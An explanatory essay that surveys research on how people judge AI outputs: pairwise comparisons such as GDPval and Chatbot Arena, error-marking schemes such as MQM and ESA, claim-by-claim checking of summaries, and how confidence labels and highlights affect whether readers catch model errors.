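If two summaries both omit the repayment clause, one of them can still win the comparison. In OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared models' work with work by human experts on 220 tasks, such as preparing a legal document or a spreadsheet. The judges weren't told which was which, although style sometimes gave it away, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, but that figure doesn't show how often its work left out something important.

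An output that loses to an expert's work can be anything from slightly worse to dangerous, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losing outputs were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In 23% of the ratings, the expert reversed the original verdict and preferred GPT-5's work. An employer deciding whether to use the model without supervision would learn more from these ratings than from the win rate.

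Ties are another difficulty, because forcing a choice between two equally good outputs adds noise, but allowing ties means deciding how to count them. GDPval counts a tie as half a win. On this basis, the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, compared with about half the time for random choices between evenly matched outputs. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from an expert's, and so was lower for close comparisons, where careful judgement matters most.

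The number of possible pairs also grows quickly. Eight outputs make 28 pairs, 40 make 780 and 100 make 4,950. Judges don't need to see every pair, because the Bradley–Terry formula can estimate the missing results from the comparisons they do make. At ten comparisons per output, 100 outputs require 500 choices, since each choice covers two outputs. The compared pairs must still link all the outputs to each other, directly or through other outputs, or the formula can't place them on one scale.

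### Voting by the public

The best-known use of pairwise comparison is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a request and see answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or says that both are bad before learning the models' names. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024) found that visitors' votes matched experts' choices 72% to 83% of the time, while experts matched each other 79% to 90% of the time. It attributes most of the difference to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

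The "both are bad" button adds an absolute verdict to the comparison, so researchers can track how each kind of judgement changes over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. On 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But when voters chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

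Harder requests could have produced the same pattern. The vote records don't include the requests, so Chen and colleagues relied on labels for features such as language and difficulty. The rise also appeared for easy English requests, and among votes from the same network address over time. They suggest that people expect more as models improve, which seems likely. Across all models on the site, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" at the start and 20.6% at the end, although the models had improved a lot. A company that tracks how many outputs its staff accept could therefore miss large improvements. Comparing new outputs with a fixed set of old ones would avoid this.

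Ties made up 18.7% of the votes but hardly affected the ranking. When Chen and colleagues left them out, the new ratings correlated almost perfectly with the old ones. If a pair has only ten votes, though, the way ties are counted could easily decide the winner.

#### Can companies game the ranking?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Since every rating is partly luck, the highest of several tends to be too high. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. That gap is within the margin of error and corresponds to a win rate of only 52% for the higher-rated copy, but four other models ranked between the two.

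It is less clear how much companies gained. Singh and colleagues report two conflicting simulation results, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and a gain of about 50 from testing 20. Several of them worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

They were also concerned that models can learn what Arena's voters like. When they trained a model with more data from the site, its win rate on a test built from similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited.

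According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the bias from selecting the best version disappears quickly as new votes arrive. New votes do remove the bias that comes from luck, but they would not remove the advantage of choosing the version that best suits voters' tastes, which may include a liking for long or confident answers. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies may still test several versions privately. Arena now marks the rating of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its public release. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly withdrawn 205 models.

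### When experts disagree about which is better

Experts may not agree on comparisons any more than on scores. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by a model. One proposal counted as preferred to another if the same researcher had scored it higher. At first, other researchers agreed with these preferences only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

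The researchers then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. When Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, agreement with people outside the discussion was 68%. They also required a gap of at least two points between the scores and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate expert agreement at 77%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time.

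The 77% applies to clear cases, not to the typical choice between two proposals. Discussion alone doesn't seem to have helped, because agreement afterwards was 49% across all levels of confidence. The 77% is also a rough estimate. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues had to combine scores from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both.

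Recordings of the discussions show why researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. Comparing proposals instead of scoring them would not have resolved any of these disagreements.

### Do criteria explain people's choices?

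People who use a rubric assume that good work consists of qualities they can name. If so, scores on those qualities should predict which of two outputs people prefer. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested this with 5,074 pairs of long answers to questions. Software scored each answer on nine criteria, and a simple formula combined the scores, using weights fitted to the data. On pairs not used to fit the weights, the formula predicted 68% of people's choices, where guessing would get about 50%. GPT-4o, judging the answers directly, predicted 69%.

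This result is better than it sounds, because if people agree with each other on only 70% to 80% of such choices, as in GDPval and Arena, no formula could get close to 100%. So the criteria may capture much of what people's choices have in common, although Jahan and colleagues don't report how often people agreed on these pairs.

Coherence had the greatest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41), while factual accuracy had very little (0.05). People may care more about accuracy than its weight suggests, because the software may have measured it badly and people can't reward accuracy they can't check. The weights are also hard to interpret when criteria overlap, which may be why relevance had a negative weight. About 70% of the pairs came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the "preferred" answer was the one with more votes, so many of the voters never compared two answers side by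 side.

Judges can also explain their own choices. GDPval's experts wrote a justification for each one, and Patwardhan and colleagues sorted these by theme. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they had not followed the instructions, whereas GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. The researchers then told GPT-5 to check its layout and avoid excess length, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

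## Does marking individual errors work better than an overall score?

If the charity's staff member gives a summary 3 out of 5, a colleague still doesn't know which sentence to correct. The staff member could instead highlight each mistake or check the summary one claim at a time. Both methods produce a list of faults as well as a score, and there is some evidence that people judge long summaries more consistently claim by claim than as a whole. However, professional translators ranked translation systems in nearly the same order with a plain score as they did by marking errors, which weakens the case for marking errors. Highlighting mistakes and checking claims can also both miss what an output leaves out.

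### Two ways to take an output apart

Suppose a funding agreement has five terms. The foundation pays £60,000 over two years. The charity's first report is due by 30 April. The charity arranges an annual audit. It may spend the grant on salaries and equipment. If the project ends early, it must repay whatever it hasn't spent. A model writes this summary:

> The foundation will pay the charity £60,000 over two years. The charity must send its first report by 30 June, and the foundation will arrange an annual yearly audit. The charity may spend the grant on salaries and equipment.

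The best-known scheme for marking errors is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which researchers developed for translations. In the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used, the judge takes these steps:

1. Highlight the faulty words, known as the span.
2. Choose the type of error from a list, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar.
3. Rate its severity. A major error may mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but harmless.
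4. Add 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one.

With types adapted to summaries, the result might be:

| Marked words | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30 June" | Wrong date | Major | 5 |
| "the foundation will arrange" | Duty given to the wrong party | Major | 5 |
| "annual yearly" | Awkward style | Minor | 1 |
| (nothing to highlight) | Omission: repayment condition | Major | 5 |

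The total is 16, where 0 is perfect.

In claim checking, the judge splits the output into statements that can each be true or false, looks for each one in the source, and reports the share that the source supports:

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| The grant is £60,000 | Yes |
| The foundation pays it over two years | Yes |
| The first report is due by 30 June | No, 30 April |
| The foundation arranges the audit | No, the charity does |
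| The audit is annual | Yes |
| The charity may spend the grant on salaries | Yes |
| The charity may spend the grant on equipment | Yes |

The source supports five of the summary's seven claims, or 71%. The judge has found the wrong date and the misplaced duty. The clumsy wording doesn't affect the score, and she doesn't check the repayment condition because the summary makes no claim about it.

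Error points add up, so a long output with a few mistakes can look worse than a short one that is mostly wrong. Dividing the points by the number of words helps. A claim score can instead make a longer output look better. If the model added three trivial but true claims, the score would rise from five out of seven to eight out of ten, although both mistakes would remain.

### How much worse is a major error?

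Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5, which best balanced keeping the ranking of systems stable with telling the systems apart. That is a sensible way to choose a weight for ranking translation systems, but it doesn't show that a wrong date harms a reader five times as much as a clumsy phrase.

The weight given to a serious error can decide which output scores better. Suppose one summary has a single wrong date and another has seven clumsy phrases, which count for 1 penalty point each, or 7 in total. The summary with the wrong date scores better if that error counts for 5 points, but worse if it counts for 10.

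MQM's general guidelines also suggest a "critical" level worth 100 points, compared with 10 for a major error. Freitag and colleagues left it out because what counts as critical depends on how people will use the text. A hospital or charity knows how its text will be used, so it can define critical errors in advance and reject any text that contains one.

### Better method or better judges?

Freitag and colleagues tested MQM on news translations from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly event where people judge competing systems. Professional translators marked errors in ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English. Some of the sets came from human translators. The researchers also collected plain scores from 0 to 6 from online crowd workers and a separate group of professionals.

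These are the ranks that each method gave to the human translations:

| Method | Judges | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's 0–100 score | Researchers and translators (German), crowd workers (English) | 1, 4, 10 | 9 |
| 0–6 score | Crowd workers | 1, 2, 5 | 2, 7 |
| 0–6 score | Professionals | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Error marking (MQM) | Professionals | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |

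WMT's judges compared the English output with one of the two human translations, so only the other has a rank, which was last.

WMT's ranking differs sharply from MQM's, which casts doubt on WMT's original results. But changing the judges made more difference than changing the method. When professionals gave plain scores, they also ranked the human translations first, and their ranking of the machines was close to MQM's. Freitag and colleagues conclude that professionals' plain scores seem sufficient for an evaluation like WMT's.

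They recommend MQM when systems are close in quality. Their example is a pair of Chinese-to-English systems whose plain scores differ by only 0.04, while their MQM scores differ by 0.29. However, MQM scores are more spread out in general. As a share of the range between the best and worst machine translation systems, the gap is 29% on the plain scale and 35% on MQM's, so the example is weak evidence that MQM makes finer distinctions.

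A clearer advantage of marking errors is that it shows developers what to fix, so it is more useful to them than an average score of 3.68 out of 6. Among the German translations, those by machines had over four times as many penalty points for mistranslation as the two ordinary human translations. The human translations had more penalty points for adding things that weren't in the source. One system, eTranslation, had the best fluency score of any machine but ranked fourth of the seven for accuracy.

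### A faster way to mark errors

Choosing among about twenty error types takes time and training. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). The judge highlights each error and labels it major or minor, without naming its type, then scores the passage from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible.

The researchers compared ESA with MQM on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one person. The typical judge took 34 seconds per passage with ESA and 49 with MQM. ESA judges also don't need training in MQM's error categories, and MQM specialists earned twice as much per hour. The researchers compared both sets of judgments with earlier MQM marks that WMT had collected from other professionals. ESA and the new MQM marks each put 94.9% of the 78 possible pairs of translators in the same order as the earlier marks.

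Agreement on single passages was far lower. Every method, including plain scores, had a correlation with the standard of between 0.17 and 0.25, where 1 would be perfect. One judge's marks are therefore much better evidence of which system is best over hundreds of passages than of whether a particular passage is good.

Kocmi and colleagues argue that marking errors first makes the score more reliable. WMT's earlier plain scores agreed less with the standard's ranking of systems, but different people gave them under different conditions. A cleaner test would have similar judges score the same translations with and without marking errors first.

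There is better evidence for keeping an overall score after judges have marked the errors. Researchers planted errors by replacing a few words with random ones. ESA judges highlighted the planted words only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM judges. But ESA judges scored the damaged version lower than the original 86% of the time. Some of those lower scores are due to chance, because two scores for the same passage are seldom identical. Still, judges seem to notice some errors that they don't mark.

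#### Several outputs on one screen

ESA can also be combined with comparison. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators saw up to four Japanese translations of an English document side by side. They marked the errors in each translation and scored each one separately, using written descriptions of what the scores mean. Separate scores show whether the best translation is any good, which a simple choice between two outputs does not.

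| | One translation per screen | Three per screen |
|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 78 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Average gap between two judges' scores | 20.0 points | 17.0 points |
| Average gap between a judge's own repeat scores | 9.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Errors marked per passage | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Judges may have been faster partly because they marked fewer errors (last row). Without a list of the real errors, nobody can tell whether they missed some or raised fewer false alarms. Neighbouring translations had little effect on scores. A translation lost about half a point on average when a stronger one was on the screen.

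Clearer instructions helped even with one translation per screen. In a smaller experiment, a tutorial, better guidelines and a scale with described levels reduced the average gap between judges from 15.9 to 13.4 points. The judges took 11% longer but marked more errors.

#### What WMT does now

WMT has moved from crowd ratings to these methods. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators used ESA for most of the language pairs that people judged, and MQM for two. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but people rated it considerably below the best systems. Human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, so ranking them first is no longer a good sign that an evaluation method works.

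WMT (2026) chose contrastive ESA for the 2026 evaluation. It also decided to count a failure to follow instructions as an error, and to have people judge every system but see the weaker ones less and less often.

### Do judges mark the same errors?

According to *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), judges who mark errors decide both whether there is an error and where it begins and ends. Two judges may agree that the date in the charity's summary is wrong, but one highlights "30 June" and the other highlights the whole clause. A checklist avoids this problem because everyone answers the same questions.

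Kocmi and colleagues asked MQM judges to repeat their work after two months. To allow for different boundaries, the researchers counted two marked errors as a match if they shared even one character. Only 29% of the errors matched, and only 8% did when the severity and detailed type also had to be the same. With such a generous rule for overlap, most of the inconsistency must come from whether judges mark something as an error at all.

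The number of errors found also depends heavily on who marks them. WMT's MQM judges marked 3.37 errors per passage, while the MQM judges Kocmi and colleagues hired marked 0.53 in the same translations. The two groups still ranked the systems in much the same order, presumably because each group was about equally strict with every system. So a company can compare two models if the same people mark both, but it shouldn't compare its error count with another team's.

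Agreement was higher in the study by Freitag and colleagues. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives that study's figures as 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, and describes them as significantly better than those for plain scores.

Splitting one mistake into two marks can distort the total. If a judge highlights both "the foundation" and "will arrange" in the charity's summary, the summary loses 10 points instead of 5 for the misplaced duty. ESA reduces this problem by using the judge's own score rather than the sum of her marks.

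### Checking a long summary claim by claim

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people judge long summaries more consistently when they judge them piece by piece. The 120 summaries covered science fiction stories and biomedical papers and averaged over 200 words. Some judges rated how faithful a whole summary was to its source. Others marked each short unit, often a clause, as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the share of faithful units. Three people judged each summary under each method.

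This is how far the three judges' scores typically spread around their average, on a 100-point scale:

| Summaries | Whole summary | Unit by unit |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Part of the improvement comes from averaging many answers, as with the itemised instruments in the kidney study. For the stories, it may also reflect a change of judges, since the whole-summary ratings came from an earlier study. Krishna and colleagues have some evidence that the smaller spread doesn't just mean the unit scores were bunched together. The unit scores gave more precise correlations with automatic measures, which bunching alone would not do. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

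That experiment measured only agreement. In another test, the researchers planted errors such as wrong names in 50 units from human-written summaries and left 50 units unchanged. Judges who worked unit by unit were right 93% of the time. The researchers didn't test how many of these errors people would catch when giving each summary an overall rating.

The work is slow. In that test, judges took a median of 41 seconds per unit, but almost two minutes for each of the first five, as they got to know the story. At 41 seconds per claim, the charity would need about 20 minutes to check 30 claims. Automatically highlighting the relevant sentences of the source sped up the first few units but didn't save time overall or make judges more accurate. Most of the surveyed judges said they needed to read the whole source.

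#### Is it enough to check half?

Krishna and colleagues also calculated the effect of having each judge check only a random half of the units. The ranking of summaries stayed close to the ranking from checking every unit, with a correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, but the spread between judges grew by 30% to 40%. For the biomedical papers, checking 30% of the units or fewer gave less consistent scores than rating the whole summary.

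Checking a random half of the claims suits comparisons between systems that make many mistakes, as the summarisers in the study did. It is much riskier for deciding whether to use one good summary. If a summary makes 20 claims and one is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 50% chance of missing it. With three false claims, the chance of missing all of them is about 11%. Someone short of time would do better to check every claim about money, dates and duties than a random half.

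### What both methods miss

An omission leaves no words to highlight in the output and no claim to check. MQM lets the judge highlight the missing passage in the source, and ESA has a "missing" tag, but the judge still has to notice the gap. Omissions are easier to notice in translation, where every source sentence should have a counterpart. A summary is supposed to leave most things out, so the judge has to know which omissions matter.

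The remedy is to check from the source as well. Before reading the summary, the member of staff can list the terms that the trustees need to know, then look for each one in the summary. The invented agreement has five such terms. The summary gets two right, gets two wrong and omits one, so it conveys only 40% of the terms accurately, even though 71% of its claims are supported.

Statements can also be true individually but misleading together. Suppose a summary says that the foundation will pay the second £30,000 next April and that the charity aims to help 200 families. Both statements match the agreement, so a claim checker who checks them separately would pass both. But if the agreement makes the second payment depend on reaching 200 families, the trustees may wrongly treat the money as certain. The checker also needs to ask about the summary as a whole, for example what a trustee would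 believe after reading it.

Poor structure is hard to mark for a similar reason. No single phrase is wrong in the summary that buries the repayment condition below a paragraph about logos. An overall score can reflect the poor structure, which claim checking misses. Krishna and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to a summary's coherence or to its choice of what to include. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that even MQM and ESA lean strongly towards accuracy. That matters more as models make fewer factual errors and differ more in how well they write.

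### Error marking or a checklist?

Unlike a checklist, error marking can record a fault that nobody listed in advance, such as the misplaced duty. MQM has a fixed list of error types, but one of them is "other", which accounted for 0.5% of the errors in the German translations. A checklist is better at prompting the judge to look for omissions. If she is asked about repayment conditions, she goes back to the agreement to check, but she may not if she is only told to mark all errors.

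Error marking is also harder for the judge, who has to recognise errors unprompted and decide how serious they are. This is probably why professionals and crowd workers judged the same translations so differently. Qualified people can be hard to find even for a major evaluation. WMT removed English to Korean from its 2026 test of automatic evaluators because it couldn't obtain human judgements.

The charity could use the marked errors as notes for an error analysis. The resulting checklist should leave a space for anything else that looks wrong.

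## What helps ordinary readers catch errors?

Professional translators and online crowd workers judged the same translations very differently, and most chatbot users are closer to the crowd workers. Without help, they barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Red marks on real errors can help them a great deal, but highlights that make a wrong answer look well supported do harm. Checking a claim against other sources is probably more dependable, though the best studies of that habit concern websites rather than model outputs.

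### How well people do unaided

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed a screenshot of a chatbot conversation to 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw one answer, either correct or badly wrong, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong answers recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and gave a starting dose five times too high.

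People viewed the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. A randomly chosen correct answer would be rated higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 55% of the time, with ties counted as half. People rated the medical answers lower than the others, but this seems to have been due to a general wariness about the topic, which lowered the ratings of correct and incorrect answers alike.

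Nobody in that experiment had to act on the answer, so people had little reason to study it. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 90 people to choose delivery vehicles for an imaginary business, each time picking whichever of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others a tool built on GPT-3.5.

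On four routine pairs of cars, the search engine's users and the model's users both chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and the model's users needed about half as long. The researchers had picked the fifth pair because the model tended to get it wrong, giving one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, 93% of the search engine's users chose correctly, compared with 47% of the model's users. The wrong figure was oddly small for a large car, but nobody who saw it asked about it again. Afterwards, the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally.

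### How people say they check

People describe themselves as fairly careful. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and only 14 said they always did. About 45% were "quite" or "extremely" confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy.

The most common ways of checking were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave, and seeing what other people had written about the topic. The least common were comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was. People reported these habits themselves and may have made them sound better than they are. But the survey is consistent with the experiment. Most of the checking people described involves looking outside the answer, and the experiment, in which people could only read a screenshot, shows how little they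 can do without that.

### Labels for confidence and sources

In the same experiment, Warren and colleagues tested whether a cue beside the answer would help. Each person saw one of six versions:

- the answer alone
- a label under the answer giving high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach", or advice to double-check

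The cues made little difference, and no two versions differed significantly in how accurate people thought the answer was. People trusted answers with the plain confidence label or the source icons slightly more than answers with a percentage. The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked about trust and overall impressions again. This time the differences between the versions disappeared, and whether the answer had been right mattered far more than anything else.

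Cues may still be useful despite that disappearance, because a reader who already knows an answer is wrong doesn't need a warning. This design couldn't show whether cues help readers who don't yet know. The researchers assigned high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the labels carried no information about errors.

The design does show how strongly a label can sway people. Among those who saw a confidence cue, high confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77, and correct answers were rated higher than wrong ones by the same amount. So a wrong answer with a high-confidence label would look about as accurate as a right answer with a low-confidence one. People also lost more trust in the chatbot when they learned that an answer with a high-confidence label was wrong.

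Readers may also misunderstand what the label means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was correct or came from the source. One assumed that a confident chatbot had already verified the answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". She had mistaken confidence for a verdict, and a colour can stand for either of these or for a level of risk.

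### Red and green marks that worked

Spatharioti and colleagues ran an early direct test of red and green highlighting. In a second experiment, 120 people chose between three pairs of cars with the help of GPT-3. One group saw plain answers. For another, the tool highlighted each measurement in green if the model had given that number a probability above 50% when it wrote it, and in red otherwise. A third group saw only the red marks. The model was likely to be wrong on the third pair:

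| Highlighting | Correct choices on the third pair |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red and green | 58% |
| Red only | 53% |

Both kinds of highlighting at least doubled the share of correct choices. With about 40 people in each group, the gap between 58% and 53% is about two people, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding green marks helps.

The colours worked because they prompted people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who began by asking the tool for the whole comparison, 2 of 19 without colours asked a useful follow-up question on the second pair, where the answer was right, and 2 of 19 did so on the third, where it was wrong. With colours, 5 of 24 did so on the second pair and 15 of 31 on the third. The red marks led more people to check the wrong answer, but also led to a few more unnecessary checks of the right one.

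The experiment's design favoured the colours. The researchers gave the model the true measurements for every request except the first one on the third pair, so the red marks tended to fall on the errors, and anyone who asked again would probably get the right figure. Outside the laboratory, a model can be confidently wrong and can repeat its mistake when asked again. Even in the experiment, more than 40% of people who saw the colours chose the wrong car.

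### Highlights that made wrong answers convincing

Highlights that mark something other than possible errors can make errors harder to catch. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the key facts in a question, then the same facts wherever the answer used them, to make the reasoning easier to follow. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with up to two minutes for each. Half the answers in the pool were correct, and each student saw either only highlighted answers or only plain ones.

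| | With highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers caught | 55% | 72% |

The students worked faster with highlights but missed many more errors. Given how much individual students varied, the increase in missed errors is probably real, but the small gain on right answers could easily be luck.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so highlights should still improve readers' accuracy overall. If the figures hold, that is true whenever fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. But overall accuracy hides what happens to the errors. Suppose a student judges 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong:

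| | With highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly | 81 or 82 | 78 |
| Right answers rejected | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 or 5 | 3 |

Someone who wants quick help with homework might accept that exchange, but a nurse checking doses should not.

Explanations carry a similar risk. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that people relied more on answers that came with explanations, even when the answers were wrong. Accepting a wrong output because a model produced or endorsed it is called overreliance. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A reader can look for contradictions without knowing the subject, but many wrong answers are consistent, such as the snake-plant answer that recommended daily watering.

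Clickable sources worked best in that study, increasing people's reliance on correct answers and reducing it on incorrect ones. Highlighted reasoning improved reliance on one type of answer but worsened it on the other. Warren and colleagues' summary of the study reports that people who checked the sources were better at telling when to rely on the answer, though some overreliance remained.

### Trust and convenience are poor substitutes for errors caught

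In much of the research on colours, people report how they feel about them. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) showed 208 IBM employees several ways of colouring an answer from red to green according to how well it matched a source. In the first of two experiments, the answer listed Beyoncé's films and was about half wrong. For example, it called the comedy *Austin Powers in Goldmember* a documentary.

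People liked it best when every phrase had a colour. On a seven-point scale, their trust in the system rose from 2.6 to 3.3 in the first experiment and from 2.8 to 3.7 in the second. They also found it easier to judge the answer's accuracy in the first experiment, but the small gain in the second could have been chance. Colouring single words instead of phrases made judging harder in the second experiment, where the texts contained more marked words.

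It isn't obvious that people should trust a system more after it shows them that half its answer is wrong. Do and colleagues argue that the colours moved trust towards the right level. People who had thought the plain answer inaccurate trusted the system more after seeing the colours, and those who had thought it accurate trusted it less. But people who start with unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle when asked again, so this could have happened even if the colours had no such effect. Neither experiment counted how many errors people caught.

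People can trust an answer more while finding its accuracy harder to judge. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the first experiment, also describes two ways of linking the answer to its source, with reference numbers or by highlighting the relevant source passages. Both raised trust, but people said they made accuracy harder to judge. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) likewise found that people's trust in source-based answers did not always match the answers' quality.

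*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), a study of 148 people, found that strategies that hid or blurred the less factual content earned more trust than the alternatives. A developer who aimed only for trust might therefore conceal the doubtful parts. Removing a false claim protects readers from it, but if the system removes a true one by mistake, they have no way of noticing.

### Putting the marks in the right place

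Readers can rely on a colour more easily when it shows the result of a simple comparison instead of a model's confidence. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* with 26 people who write or produce stories about climate change. A model supplied quotations from research documents, and software searched for each quotation in its source. Green underlines meant a close match, yellow a partial match and red a weak one.

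The warnings were nearly always justified. Of 1,340 quotations, 84 had a yellow or red underline, and the researchers found that 79 of these were faulty. The model had made up 37 and attributed 36 to the wrong source, and the other six were paraphrases. The researchers didn't review the green quotations, so the share of all faulty quotations that got a warning is unknown. A green underline also doesn't show whether the source is right or whether the quotation is misleading out of context.

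People noticed the underlines. They hovered over citations about six times as often as without them, and more often over doubtful quotations than over sound ones. They opened an average of 2.6 source documents instead of 1.8, but that difference could be due to chance. Only the underlined quotations were clickable, so some of the extra attention may have come from the links. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether people kept fewer faulty quotations in their scripts.

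Readers of a long answer also have to decide which doubts are worth checking. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that ranks the most doubtful details by priority, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. They compared it with labels that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. Eighteen people used both, and each time they could make up to five checks on a long answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate.

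| | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 22 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Checks spent on something that was correct | 0.1 of 5 | 1.8 of 5 |
| Correct judgements on the checked items | 72.5% | 62.5% |

U-Lens clearly helped people focus their checks on real errors. It's less clear whether U-Lens helped them judge what they found, because the ten-point difference in the last row wasn't statistically significant. Sentence labels may have done worse partly because they marked too many sentences and didn't show which detail was in doubt. One person asked of such labels, "what exactly are you questioning?"

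Six of the 18 participants worried that the tool broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully, and another said there was "no way" of catching an error in a sentence that the tool had left unmarked. Leaving out green marks therefore doesn't solve the problem of false reassurance, because when some passages are marked red, readers may treat the rest as if it were marked green.

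### When does a colour help?

These results fit a simple calculation. Suppose that a reader can catch an error only if she stops to check the passage that contains it. Let *s* be the share of errors with a red mark, *r* the chance that she checks a red passage, and *g* the chance that she checks a green or unmarked one. Then

share of errors checked = s × r + (1 − s) × g

If she would check a share *b* of passages without any colours, colours help her only when

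s > (b − g) / (r − g)

With invented figures, say she normally checks 30% of passages. When there are colours, she checks 80% of the red passages and only 10% of the rest. The red marks must then cover more than 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%, of the errors before she is better off:

| Errors with a red mark | Errors she checks with colours | Errors she checks without colours |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 30% |
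| 50% | 45% | 30% |
| 10% | 17% | 30% |

The last row would be 35% instead of 17% if she still checked 30% of the green passages. So colours have to track errors, and green must not stop people from checking. The better the marks track errors, the less harm it does when readers check other passages less carefully. The same is true of other warnings, including AI-written critiques.

The car experiment was designed so that red marks covered most of the errors. Nguyen and colleagues' highlights marked where a fact came from and had no connection with errors, but readers seem to have taken them as a reason to be less careful. Ordinary confidence scores fall somewhere between the two in how well they match errors, depending on the model and the task. Do and colleagues cite one analysis of computer code that found no correlation between a model's confidence and errors.

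The calculation leaves out false alarms. Warren and colleagues describe a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of answers reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. A scheme that marks half the page red will catch most errors but waste most of the reader's time on false alarms. Colours, like error marking, also don't show what an answer has left out.

An organisation can measure *s* before giving its staff a colour scheme. The charity could collect 30 summaries with known errors, run the tool on them and count how many errors it marks red. If it marks only a few, the charity should leave the colours off.

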